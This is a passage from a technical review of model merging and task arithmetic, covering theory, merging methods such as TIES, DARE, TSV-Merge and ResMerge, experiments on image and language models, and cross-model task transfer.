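Zhou and colleagues approach the question from the training process. Suppose each specialist takes a single step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, computed on all of its data at once. Its weight task vector is then $-\eta\nabla L_t(\theta_{\text{pre}})$, where $L_t$ is the task's loss, and

$$\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\sum_t\tau_t=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\lambda\eta\,\nabla\sum_t L_t(\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

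The right-hand side is one step of training on all the tasks together, with learning rate $\lambda\eta$.

This equivalence is exact, but it doesn't guarantee a good model. In the example above, one step on the squared error $\tfrac12(f-1)^2$ gives $\tau_A=\eta(1,0)$ and $\tau_B=\eta(1,1)$. Their sum, $\eta(2,1)$, is exactly the joint step, and its outputs are $2\eta$ and $3\eta$. The best choice of $\eta$, about 0.38, gives 0.77 and 1.15. A second step of joint training would raise the first output and lower the second, and training would eventually reach $(1,0)$. Further steps by the specialists can't make that correction, because neither is trained on the other's error.

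After more than one step, the sum and the jointly trained model differ by a term of order $\eta^2$. This term comes from multiplying the curvature of each task's loss by the accumulated difference between the specialist's gradient and the joint gradient. Zhou and colleagues bound it for feed-forward networks, but their bound grows roughly with the square of the number of passes through the data and the cube of the product of all the layers' sizes. The bound is probably too loose to be useful in practice for a deep network.

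The coefficient $\lambda$ also stops acting like a learning rate after the first step. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) compares multiplying a finished vector by $\lambda$ with rerunning the training at learning rate $\lambda\eta$. Both multiply the accumulated gradient by $\lambda$, but they differ in the leading correction for how earlier steps changed later gradients. The rerun multiplies this correction by $\lambda^2$, while scaling the vector multiplies it only by $\lambda$. At a coefficient of 0.3, the scaled vector has more than three times as much of this correction as the rerun.

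Real fine-tuning meets none of the conditions for exact equivalence. It takes hundreds or thousands of steps on small batches, usually with an optimiser such as Adam that rescales the gradient separately for every weight. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case and treat the theorem as an approximation. Early gradients in their vision experiments were closely aligned (cosine similarities above 0.8), which makes the approximation look reasonable.

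*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026), an outside test, found that merging specialists kept much less of their gains than training one model on all the data. Khan and colleagues turned ten claims from the merging literature into numerical predictions before running their experiments. Their model, Laya, has 421 million weights and answers multiple-choice questions in one pass. They trained five specialists, for example one that resists misleading instructions hidden in the text. Four of the five beat a plain fine-tune at their own skill, so they merged those four and measured how much of each one's gain survived. The average of the four kept 52%, while two joint training runs on all the data kept 120% and 116%. (A joint model can exceed 100% because it also learns from the other specialists' examples.) Larger coefficients didn't close the gap. Adding half of each vector kept 75%, and adding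 the full vectors kept 42% and lowered general accuracy by 9 points.

Khan and colleagues had predicted this failure because their specialists trained for four passes in small batches, which is many more steps than the one the theorem covers. They used one small model and synthetic data, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings. Still, task arithmetic is hard to describe as approximate joint training when joint training does more than twice as well. The gradient view is more useful for explaining why models merge well after short fine-tuning than for predicting how good the merged model will be.

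### Tasks that overlap, agree or conflict

The proofs so far concern linear models or single steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, analyse a transformer with its nonlinear parts intact, but they greatly simplify the model and the data. The model has one layer and one attention head. Every input is a set of tokens, some equal to a pattern $\mu$ or its opposite $-\mu$ and the rest irrelevant. The label is whichever of the two patterns appears more often. Two tasks differ only in their patterns, so their relationship is described by a single number, $\alpha=\mu_1^\top\mu_2$, which is positive for aligned tasks, zero for irrelevant ones and negative for contradictory ones.

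Li and colleagues add the first task's vector in full and the second with coefficient $\lambda$. They prove that the model does both tasks well if $\alpha\ge0$ and $\lambda$ is at least $1-\alpha+\beta$ but not too large, where $\beta$ is a small constant. A larger $\alpha$ means that the tasks agree more, so less of the second vector has to be added. For contradictory tasks, they find no $\lambda$ that gives a small error on both. Forgetting the second task while keeping the first is possible when the tasks are irrelevant to each other or contradictory, and gets harder as they become more aligned.

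They checked this on a pre-trained image model that classified coloured digits as odd or even. In the first dataset, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In the second, the colours were either random (irrelevant), nearly the same as in the first (aligned), or reversed (contradictory).

| Relation | Best $\lambda$ for both tasks | Accuracy on first / second (%) | Best $\lambda$ for forgetting the second | Accuracy on first / second (%) |
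|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.4 | 91.8 / 88.4 | −0.6 | 95.0 / 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6 / 92.5 | 0.0 | 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5 / 62.5 | −1.0 | 94.2 / 5.0 |

The pattern matches the theory. The aligned case also resembles the two-weight example, where the best coefficient for the second vector was zero once the first had been added. The 5.0% in the last row overstates the forgetting, because guessing would score about 50%. A model that used only the first dataset's colour rule would get 95% on the first task and 5% on the reversed one, almost exactly the observed figures. So the model is probably applying the first task's rule to the second task's inputs.

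Li and colleagues found a similar result in a language model. They subtracted the vector for the first *Harry Potter* book from a version of Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion weights) trained on three books. The overlap between the model's continuations and the real text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second *Harry Potter* and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. Subtraction therefore harms related tasks more than unrelated ones.

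The theory also covers new tasks. A suitable weighted sum of the known tasks' vectors can solve a new task only if at least one of the overlaps $\gamma_i$ between its pattern and theirs is not zero. This is the opposite of the condition for disentanglement, because a vector can help with a new task only by changing outputs outside its own task. In another coloured-digit test, coefficients of 1.2 and −0.6 gave 91.7% on a new task, compared with 88.1% for the better single vector at full strength and 92.2% for direct fine-tuning. But the search over coefficients used accuracy on the new task, and the single vector got no such tuning. Li and colleagues also had to lower a threshold in the theorem from just above 1 to just above 0.2 to match the predicted region of good coefficients to the observed one.

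Two of the assumptions matter a lot outside this simple setting. One is the hinge loss, which is zero once an output is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. The outputs of 1.5 and 2 in the two-weight example therefore have zero loss. Overlap between agreeing tasks is harmful only when the size of the output matters, not just the winning label. If task B instead requires −1 at $(1,1)$, its smallest solution is $(-0.5,-0.5)$, and the sum gives 0.5 on A and 0 on B. Scaling both weight changes by the same coefficient leaves the output on B at 0, although the weights $(1,-2)$ solve both tasks.

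The proof also assumes that the model starts from random weights, where Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that addition fails completely. The two results are probably compatible, because Li and colleagues' tokens already contain each task's pattern as a clean direction. With real images, earlier layers have to compute such directions, which a random network hasn't learned to do.

Li and colleagues also prove that their guarantees still hold when each weight change is replaced by a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of low-rank change. This is unsurprising, since their setting has one pattern per task. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) reaches a related conclusion from gradients, which tend to have low-rank structure that task vectors inherit.

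### Separate features and right angles

Disentanglement describes a successful merge but doesn't explain what in the network produces it. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose that a good pre-trained model uses different internal features for different tasks, where each column of a weight matrix counts as one feature. If tasks A and B depend on separate sets of columns, then each column either hardly changed during fine-tuning on B or doesn't affect outputs on A's inputs. B's vector therefore has no effect on A.

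This argument holds only under strong assumptions. It assumes that the first-order expansion is accurate, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had shown that it is inaccurate for fine-tuned CLIP models. It also assumes that the tasks share no features, which Liu and colleagues say is rarely true. In the two-weight example, the tasks share the first weight, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Liu and colleagues use the same premise to derive a measurable prediction that columns serving different tasks should be at right angles. Their derivation is weaker. It assumes normalisation layers leave a layer's inputs uncorrelated, but layer normalisation rescales each input vector separately and doesn't remove correlations across the data. It also treats a correlation between two features as if changing one would change the other.

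As evidence, Liu and colleagues report that the angles between columns in a pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/16 cluster sharply around 90°. Random columns of that model's width (768 entries) would also typically be within about 2° of a right angle. Randomly initialised networks can't do task arithmetic, so right angles between columns aren't enough to tell whether a network supports it. They offer the angles only as a clue about models that have already been trained effectively. Even for those models, under their Bayesian argument, right angles count as evidence only to the extent that they are rare.

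Their second theorem concerns the task vectors themselves, and it is closer to practice because it allows tasks to share features. It supports OrthoReg, a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles and unit length. The proof takes three steps:

- The gradient for a typical input of task A points in nearly the same direction as A's task vector.
- B's interference with A therefore depends on the angle between the two task vectors.
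- The penalty makes that angle close to 90°, if the two tasks' weight changes behave like independent random draws.

The first step is the least realistic. If all of a task's inputs had nearly the same gradient, adding the task vector would shift the output by nearly the same amount on all of them, and fine-tuning could hardly teach the model to tell classes apart. Without that step, orthogonal task vectors can still interfere. Suppose task A also requires output 0 at $(0,1)$, which $\tau_A=(1,0)$ already gives, and task B requires output 2 at $(0,2)$, so that $\tau_B=(0,1)$. Adding $\tau_B$ changes A's output at $(0,1)$ from 0 to 1, even though the two vectors are orthogonal. In the third step, independent random vectors would be nearly orthogonal without any penalty, but fine-tuned vectors are not random draws.

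OrthoReg improves merging. It visibly reduced the cosine similarities between CLIP task vectors, and accuracy after adding eight tasks rose from 70.3% to 73.4% in ViT-B/32 and from 84.1% to 88.2% in ViT-L/14. Normalised accuracy, which is measured relative to the single-task models, rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9% and from 89.2% to 100.1%. Liu and colleagues interpret the last figure as a near-total absence of interference. But dividing accuracy by normalised accuracy suggests that the single-task models got worse, falling from roughly 91% to 78% in ViT-B/32 and from 94% to 88% in ViT-L/14, so part of the gain in normalised accuracy comes from a lower baseline. The penalty also controls the length of the weight changes, so these results can't establish that the angles between task vectors are responsible for the improvement.

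Khan and colleagues tried to test the orthogonality prediction directly, expecting pairs of specialists with lower cosines to keep more of their gains when averaged. The test was inconclusive because their six pairs all had cosines between 0.42 and 0.47, too narrow a range to reveal a trend. The measured rank correlation was −0.14, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.80.

Their other measurements show why the cosine can mislead. They computed each vector by subtracting the same plain fine-tune, so all the vectors share that run's random variation. Two more plain runs, with no special skill in common, had a cosine of 0.50 when compared the same way. By comparing repeated runs of two recipes, they estimated that only about 3% of a specialist vector's squared length reflects its recipe, and the rest is noise from training. If the recipe's share is that small, a cosine over the whole vector is weak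 evidence of how the skills relate. Despite cosines near 0.45, adding a partner vector at half strength did no harm on average, and the original skill was 1.4 points higher than with half of its own vector alone. Addition can therefore work without orthogonality, at least at that strength.

### Adding log-probabilities

For language models there is another way to combine specialists, which leaves their weights alone. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, run a base model $p_b$ and several specialists $p_i$ side by side and choose each next token from

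$$\log\hat p=\log p_b+\sum_i(\log p_i-\log p_b)+\text{constant}$$

This is the formula for adding weight task vectors, with log-probabilities in place of weights. The first-order expansion connects the two formulas. If a model's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) were linear in its weights, adding the specialists' task vectors would add their changes in logits, and the merged model would follow the log-probability formula exactly.

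Kumar and colleagues prove that the combined model uses every skill correctly if, at each step of the text, at most one specialist differs from the base model. This condition is weight disentanglement with the text so far as the input. Their example is a trigonometry proof that needs two identities. One specialist can apply $\sin^2x+\cos^2x=1$, another can apply $\sec^2x-\tan^2x=1$, and the base model can do the algebra. The combined model can write the whole proof, which neither specialist could finish alone. This is a limited form of task composition, because each step uses at most one specialist's skill.

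Fine-tuned language models are unlikely to meet the rule's assumptions exactly, because fine-tuning also shifts wording and format at steps where the skill isn't needed, and the rule multiplies those small shifts together. Kumar and colleagues still report strong gains in coding without loss of mathematical performance, so the rule can help even when its assumptions hold only roughly.

A comparison that Khan and colleagues ran for another purpose bears on the link to weights. Averaging the log-probabilities of the four merged specialists kept 36% of the gains (interval 21–49%), and averaging their weights kept 52% (38–64%). If the logits were linear in the weights, both methods would produce the same model. The intervals overlap, so the difference is only weak evidence that the nonlinear part helped.

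When two specialists differ from the base model at the same step, the proofs no longer apply, but the rule can still compose tasks. Suppose the input is "Egypt" and the base model gives equal probability to *Cairo*, *Le Caire*, *Égypte* and *Egypt*. The capitals specialist gives them 0.80, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.02, and the French specialist gives them 0.02, 0.16, 0.80 and 0.02. Averaging the probabilities leaves *Le Caire* at 0.16, behind *Cairo* and *Égypte* at 0.41 each. Adding the log-probabilities puts *Le Caire* first, at 0.44 against 0.28 for each of those two, because every other answer gets only 0.02 from at least one specialist. If both specialists had given *Le Caire* 0.10 and their top answers 0.86, it would have come third.

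## Merging many fine-tuned models into one

Most of the theory above concerns two tasks. Multi-task addition gets harder with more, and the decline that Ilharco and colleagues saw between pairs of tasks and eight tasks continues beyond eight. Cho and Jang (2026), in *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank*, compare merging methods on 8, 14 and 20 image tasks, using an earlier study's scores for the existing methods. These are some of the average accuracies (%) for fully fine-tuned CLIP models:

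| Method | ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | 14 | 20 | ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 92.8 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| Plain average | 66.3 | 64.3 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 70.8 | 65.3 | 60.5 | 84.9 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| TIES | 75.1 | 68.0 | 63.4 | 86.9 | 79.5 | 75.7 |
| TSV-Merge | 85.9 | 80.1 | 77.1 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| DC-Merge | 87.1 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 90.5 |

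The specialists do about equally well on all three sets, so the decline isn't mainly due to harder tasks. For ViT-B/32, the gap between the specialists and plain task arithmetic grows from 22 points to 31. The last three methods, explained below, narrow the gap, but it still grows.

With 20 tasks on ViT-B/32, task arithmetic scores slightly below simply averaging the fine-tuned models' weights. Averaging the weights is the same as task arithmetic with a scaling coefficient of 1/20, so a search that included that value should have done about as well. The 20-task result therefore slightly understates how well adding task vectors can work.

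Merging works much less well for specialists trained with LoRA, the standard form of low-rank fine-tuning. On eight tasks, the unedited ViT-B/32 gets 47.9% and the LoRA specialists average 87.8%, but task arithmetic reaches only 52.8%. The same merge lowers average accuracy on four tasks outside the set from 78.8% to 71.1%, and on CIFAR-100 from 64.6% to 43.8%. On average, the merged model loses more on those four tasks than it gains on the eight. Cho and Jang's own method does better, with 64.6% on the eight tasks and 75.9% on the other four, but it recovers less than half of the gain from fine-tuning.

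### Conflicting signs

One cause of interference is that two specialists can change the same weight in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a remedy in three steps, which *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out as follows:

- **Trim.** In each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
- **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed changes and take the sign of the total.
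- **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the elected sign.

For weight $p$, with $\hat\tau_i^p$ as model $i$'s trimmed change and $A_p$ as the set of models whose change has the elected sign, the merged weight is

$$\theta^p=\theta_{\text{pre}}^p+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|A_p|}\sum_{i\in A_p}\hat\tau_i^p$$

Suppose that three specialists differ from the base model in five weights, and that trimming keeps each one's three largest changes. (In practice, it often keeps only 10–20%.)

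| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | $w_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| French | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sentiment | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| *Plain sum* | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Capitals, trimmed | 0.9 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| French, trimmed | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiment, trimmed | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Elected sign | + | − | − | − | + |
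| *TIES* | 0.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Trimming helps at $w_4$, where two small changes would otherwise have cancelled the sentiment model's −0.3. At $w_3$, French and sentiment both have positive changes, but the capitals change is larger than the two together, so the elected sign is negative and the merged value is −1.0. That value is ideal for capitals but worse for the other two tasks than the plain sum of −0.3. TIES resolves a conflict in favour of the largest change rather than looking for a value that works for all the tasks. In the CLIP comparison with ViT-B/32, TIES beats task arithmetic by about 4 points with eight tasks and 3 with twenty.

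DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins out each vector at random. It sets each change to zero with probability $p$ and divides the surviving ones by $1-p$, which leaves the expected value as it was:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\tau_j]=(1-p)\cdot\frac{\tau_j}{1-p}+p\cdot 0=\tau_j$$

Dropping changes at random adds noise with variance $\tau_j^2\,p/(1-p)$ to each weight, but much of this averages out when a layer sums over hundreds of inputs. With $p=0.5$, two specialists' changes both survive at only a quarter of the weights, but the surviving changes are doubled, so the expected sum is still the plain sum, including any conflicts. There is therefore little reason to expect DARE alone to beat task arithmetic, and *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference. With half the changes dropped and tuning limited to a choice between two coefficients, the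 two methods were within 1.1 points of each other on all seven vision and language models. DARE is more useful for making task vectors sparse, or as a step before TIES.

### Overlapping singular directions

TIES looks at one weight at a time, but a layer's response to an input depends on patterns across a whole matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds those patterns by writing a weight change as a sum of simple pieces:

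$$\Delta=\sum_r\sigma_r\,u_rv_r^\top,\qquad \Delta x=\sum_r\sigma_r\,(v_r^\top x)\,u_r$$

Each piece adds $u_r$ to the output in proportion to how far the input $x$ points along $v_r$. The singular value $\sigma_r$ sets the piece's strength. If the French model has a strong piece whose $v_r$ is close to the direction of typical questions about capitals, the French change will affect those questions even if no signs conflict.

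TSV-Merge treats this overlap directly. For $T$ tasks, it does the following in each layer:

1. Decompose every task's change and keep the strongest $1/T$ of its pieces.
2. Put all the tasks' $u$ vectors side by side in one matrix, and all their $v$ vectors in another.
3. Replace each matrix by the closest one whose columns are all at right angles.
4. Rebuild a single weight change from the new vectors and the original singular values, scale it, and add it to the base model.

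A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the third step. Suppose the capitals change responds to inputs along $(1,0)$ and the French change to inputs along $(0.6,0.8)$, and each task's inputs lie along its own direction. In a plain sum, a question about capitals triggers the French change at 0.6 of its full strength. The closest pair of directions at right angles is $(0.95,-0.32)$ and $(0.32,0.95)$. With these, the same question triggers the capitals change at 0.95 of its full strength and the French change at 0.32. Interference falls by almost half and the capitals change weakens only slightly, but some interference remains because the inputs still overlap.

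A layer with 768 inputs also has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other. An equal split gives eight tasks 96 directions each and twenty tasks 38 each. This is one reason to expect such methods to get worse as tasks are added.

DC-Merge builds a shared set of orthogonal directions in a similar way, projects every task's change into it, and combines the projections with a sign rule like that of TIES. Cho and Jang noticed that tasks need different numbers of directions. Changes learned from digits are concentrated in a few, while those for car models and scenes are spread over many. They therefore divide the same total number of directions unevenly among the tasks, which improves on DC-Merge by 0.1 to 0.5 points on ViT-B/32. On the original 2022 specialists for ViT-L/14, their merged model averages 94.3%, against 94.2% for the eight separate models, so that benchmark can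 barely distinguish the best methods anymore.

Another method, Iso-C, adds the task vectors and then replaces all the singular values of the sum with their mean. This strengthens directions that only one task uses, so the directions that many tasks share no longer dominate them. It also strengthens any noise among the weak directions.

### Language models

The SVD methods are known mainly for their results on image classifiers. Crisostomi, whose thesis includes TSV-Merge, notes that the SVD methods in the thesis were extensively tested only on vision models of up to 300 million weights, and that interference may follow different patterns in language models.

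Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested six merging methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each model, they took 12 public fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets of 2 to 10 and then all 12, and measured average accuracy on 16 general benchmarks. With all 12 merged, task arithmetic beat the base model by 1.02 points on average. TIES gained 0.13, as did Model Stock, which moves only part of the way from the base model to the plain average. TSV-Merge lost 2.36 points and Iso-C lost 5.36, and both got worse as the number of models grew. The sixth method raises the smallest singular values of the merged weight change. Applied to task arithmetic, it gained 1.07 points, about the same as task arithmetic alone.

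The gain from task arithmetic is small but consistent. Every merge of six or more models beat its base model, although only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned versions did. For three of the four base models, the 12-model merge also beat the best individual version. This result is closer to pooling than to multi-task addition, since the benchmarks don't measure whether the merged model kept each version's special skill.

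The ranking of the methods is less secure, because they moved the weights by very different amounts. Hitit and colleagues' formulas build Iso-C from the same sum that task arithmetic uses. Replacing $r$ singular values by their mean $\bar\sigma$ can never make a matrix longer:

$$\sqrt{r}\,\bar\sigma\;\le\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

Yet the measured changes were mostly under 50 in length for task arithmetic and from 100 to over 300 for Iso-C, so the two can't have started from the same sum at the same scale. Hitit and colleagues also describe task arithmetic as effectively averaging the vectors, which would explain the difference. TIES had the opposite problem, because its changes were too small. Their version divides by the total number of models, not just the number that agree, and uses a coefficient of 0.1, so a change that only one of 12 models makes enters the merged model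 at 1/120 of its size. They chose the coefficients in preliminary tests, and they link the losses of TSV-Merge and Iso-C to how far those methods moved the weights. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that small changes are safe with such a mixed collection than that SVD is unsuitable for language models.

A second comparison has fewer models but clearer specialities. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ResMerge*, merged three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, two for mathematics and one for general reasoning. The table gives averages (%) over four mathematics tests and four tool-use tests, and the overall score, which also covers reasoning and coding:

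| Model | Mathematics | Tool use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.5 | 45.6 | 34.3 |
| SimpleRL (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.0 | 38.6 |
| Zero (mathematics) | 38.4 | 2.3 | 29.0 |
| Reasoner (general) | 36.5 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 39.1 | 32.5 | 38.7 |
| TIES | 41.9 | 1.2 | 32.8 |
| TSV-Merge | 40.2 | 17.7 | 36.1 |
| Iso-C | 36.6 | 37.4 | 38.9 |
| ResMerge | 41.3 | 37.6 | 41.1 |

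The TIES merge has the highest mathematics score but can barely use tools. Zero had already lost that ability before the merge. When weight changes conflict, TIES favors the largest, so the merged model would lose the ability too if Zero's changes were the largest. None of the three specialists was trained to use tools, so a study that tested only the subjects they were trained on would have ranked TIES much higher.

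Sun and colleagues found that a specialist's strongest singular direction alone could restore much of its ability, but so could the remaining directions together. The strongest directions were also where the specialists conflicted most. ResMerge therefore builds the merge from the weaker directions and adds back the strongest ones only to the extent that the specialists agree. SVD merging usually assumes the opposite, that the strongest directions hold the skill and the rest are expendable. ResMerge is the best merge in the table, but its overall score is only 0.03 points higher than that of the best single specialist.

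One result from language models is more encouraging about task composition than the case Tam and colleagues tested. Crisostomi reports combining an English mathematics model with versions of Mistral-7B tuned for Romanian, Dutch, German or Japanese. An evolutionary search chose the merging recipe by scoring candidates on sample questions. On translated school mathematics problems, the merged models beat both of their parents by 10–20% in accuracy. The search matters because it selects directly for the combined skill, which a plain sum does not do.

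### Which specialists merge well

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, asked why some fine-tuned changes survive merging and others don't. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,931 multiple-choice questions about people, places and other entities, and kept the 824 it got wrong. For each question, they trained a separate LoRA adapter (a small change to the model's weights) on the relevant Wikipedia page, which corrected 639 answers. They then merged each successful adapter repeatedly with random sets of others, typically 50, and counted how often the corrected answer survived.

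Survival varied more than chance would explain. It was higher when the base model gave the correct answer nearly as much probability as its top choice, but it was almost uncorrelated with the size of the weight change (0.10). This may be because merging weakens every change, and a weakened change can still be enough to correct the answer when the two probabilities are close.

Rahamim and colleagues found the same pattern for Mistral-7B across 81 language tasks. The merged model scored higher on tasks that the base model already did well. This is weaker evidence because they measured accuracy after merging. Even if merging had completely erased an adapter, the model would return to its original accuracy and still score higher on those tasks. The question experiment avoids this problem because the base model initially got every question wrong.

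They also conclude that mergeability depends mainly on the adapter itself, since the most robust adapters survived merging about equally well with any partners. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) disputes this and says success depends on the merging method and the partners. Evidence from vision models supports a role for partners. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) predicted the outcomes of 392 two-task merges in advance, mainly from whether the two fine-tuned models represent the same images as similar. For each image, they measured the overlap between its ten nearest neighbours in one model and its ten nearest in the other. Their full score had a correlation of 0.70 with how much accuracy the merge kept, so it explains about half of the variation. The merges come from 14 different base models, so some of that variation may reflect differences between base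 models rather than between partners.

Both kinds of result can be true, because an adapter that corrects one nearly correct answer can still work after being merged with almost any other model, while a model fine-tuned to recognize traffic signs has much more learned ability that merging could damage.

### Searching outside the span

Merging methods clean up task vectors in different ways, but they usually end by choosing coefficients for the vectors, often with labelled held-out data. With nine vectors, every choice of coefficients gives a point in the same nine-dimensional slice of a weight space with millions of dimensions. This slice is the span of the vectors, shifted to start at the pre-trained weights. Yang and colleagues tested whether the best merged model lies inside it. They used the data that others use to choose coefficients to train the merged model's weights by gradient descent,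 which can move the weights outside the slice.

They did this for nine image tasks, with a tenth of the training images held out, and for four language tasks with only 361 held-out examples in total. For comparison, they ran several searches over the coefficients and reported whichever result did best on the test data, which favours the span. Average scores (%) for four of the models were:

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
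|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, best coefficients | 65.1 | 79.6 | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| Task arithmetic, then training | 80.5 | 85.9 | 69.9 | 81.5 |
| TSV-Merge, best coefficient | 78.1 | 87.5 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| TSV-Merge, then training | 83.9 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| Pre-trained model, then training | 78.5 | 85.0 | 60.8 | 65.0 |

Training the vision models after task arithmetic raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points over the best coefficients. Yang and colleagues split the weight change from this training into a part inside the span of the task vectors and a part at right angles to it. In ViT-B/32, adding only the part inside the span changed accuracy by −0.04 points, while adding the full change raised it by 17.7. Another experiment, which used less compute, added a single direction to the span, sampled random points in the enlarged region and kept the best few. This raised accuracy from 65.1%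 to 68.8%. But the added direction was a gradient, so the experiment doesn't show that good weights are easy to find without one.

These results are evidence against ending a merge with linear combination. If there is enough labelled data to tune the coefficients, there is often enough to train a better model. For images, most of the improvement then came from the labelled images, and the task vectors contributed little. Starting from the task-arithmetic merge instead of the pre-trained model gained 2.0 points in ViT-B/32 and 0.9 in ViT-L/14.

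Task vectors help much more in the language models, where the held-out sets are tiny. In Qwen3-1.7B, training from the pre-trained model reached 65.0%, while well-chosen coefficients reached 80.5% without any training of the weights. Training after task arithmetic added only one point, and in Qwen3-0.6B it did slightly worse than the best coefficients. Coefficient search also beat training in a two-task image experiment with very few pictures per class, because fitting nine coefficients (or two) is less prone to overfitting than fitting millions of weights. Addition is also useful when there are no labelled data. With only a choice between two preset coefficients, TSV-Merge reached 87.3% in ViT-L/14, more than training the pre-trained model on the held-out images.

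Staying inside the span does not always prevent forgetting, either. In Qwen3-1.7B, task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient lowered the score on a programming test from 50.7% to 21.7%. Training from the merged model brought the score back to 50.0%, even though the training data contained none of that test's problems. But in the smaller Qwen model, replacing coefficient search with training lowered programming accuracy by 5 points on average.

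### Moving a task to a different base model

All these methods need fine-tuned models that share a base model. Park and Cho's alternative, "platonic task arithmetic", transfers a record of how fine-tuning changed a model's outputs instead of transferring weights.

The record works for models like CLIP. Park and Cho take a few hundred to several thousand unlabelled pictures from a task and one caption per class. They measure the similarity between each picture and each caption before and after fine-tuning, and store the differences in a matrix $U$. The shape of $U$ depends only on the number of pictures and captions, so models of any design produce matrices of the same shape.

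The receiving model needs a weight change that would produce the same differences. Let $F$ hold its own vectors for the pictures and $G$ its vectors for the captions, one per row. Park and Cho look for a matrix $A$ such that

$$F A^\top G^\top \approx U$$

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no training. The method then multiplies the model's last layer by $I+\alpha A$, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. For two tasks, it solves for two matrices and uses their sum, $A_1+A_2$, so the addition happens in the receiving model's coordinates.

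They tested 3,360 combinations in which two tasks came from two different models and a third model, from yet another family, received them:

| Change to the receiving model | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 61.0 | 75.8 | 72.3 |
| Task 1 only | 80.6 | 59.9 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| Task 2 only | 59.5 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 70.5 |
| Both | 79.1 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
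| Both, from its own fine-tuned versions | 83.6 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 71.4 |
| Random records of the same size | 32.4 | 32.6 | 33.0 | 23.4 |

The last two rows cover a subset of 168 combinations. Adding the second task lowered accuracy on the first by only 1.5 points, and transfer kept 80% and 74% of the gains that the receiving model's own records would give. The collapse with random records shows that the content of the record matters. Fitting a small adapter to the same records, instead of changing the last layer, raised the second task's accuracy by another 4 points on a sample of combinations and almost eliminated the loss on ImageNet, but took about ten minutes per combination. Negation also transferred. Subtracting a task recorded on another model lowered accuracy on that task by 35.2 points, but also lowered it by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet.

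This is good evidence that tasks learned in one model can be added to another, but the receiving model needs pictures and class names from every task, which ordinary weight addition doesn't require. The method barely helped with car models and scenes, where even using the receiving model's own records added only about 2 points. It also worked on models that match sounds with text, but the gains were smaller, about 2 points. It can't be applied unchanged to a language model, which has no second encoder to play the role of the captions.

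Other researchers try to transfer the weight vector itself between models, for example from one release to the next. Among models with the same architecture, Park and Cho found that one such method, GradFix, gained 13.7 and 16.9 points on the two tasks, while their own method gained 20.9 and 15.7. GradFix needs labelled examples for the receiving model. Crisostomi considers transfer between releases an important application because each new release makes old fine-tuned versions obsolete, but notes that transferred vectors still work less well than fine-tuning the new model directly.

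### Merging in released models

Hitit and colleagues cite two company reports from 2025 that describe merging. They cite Cohere's report on its language model Command A for the finding that a merged model can keep much of its specialists' performance without surpassing them. The other is IBM's report on Granite Embedding R2, a family of models that turn text into vectors for search. IBM merged models trained for different objectives into a teacher, then used the teacher's outputs to train another model. Yang and colleagues' results would broadly support this use of merging as a stage before more training.

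Crisostomi argues that merging one specialist per task matters less for the strongest current models, which companies train on many tasks from the start. Merging is better suited to public collections of specialised models and to a few broad variants of the same base model, such as coding and multilingual versions.

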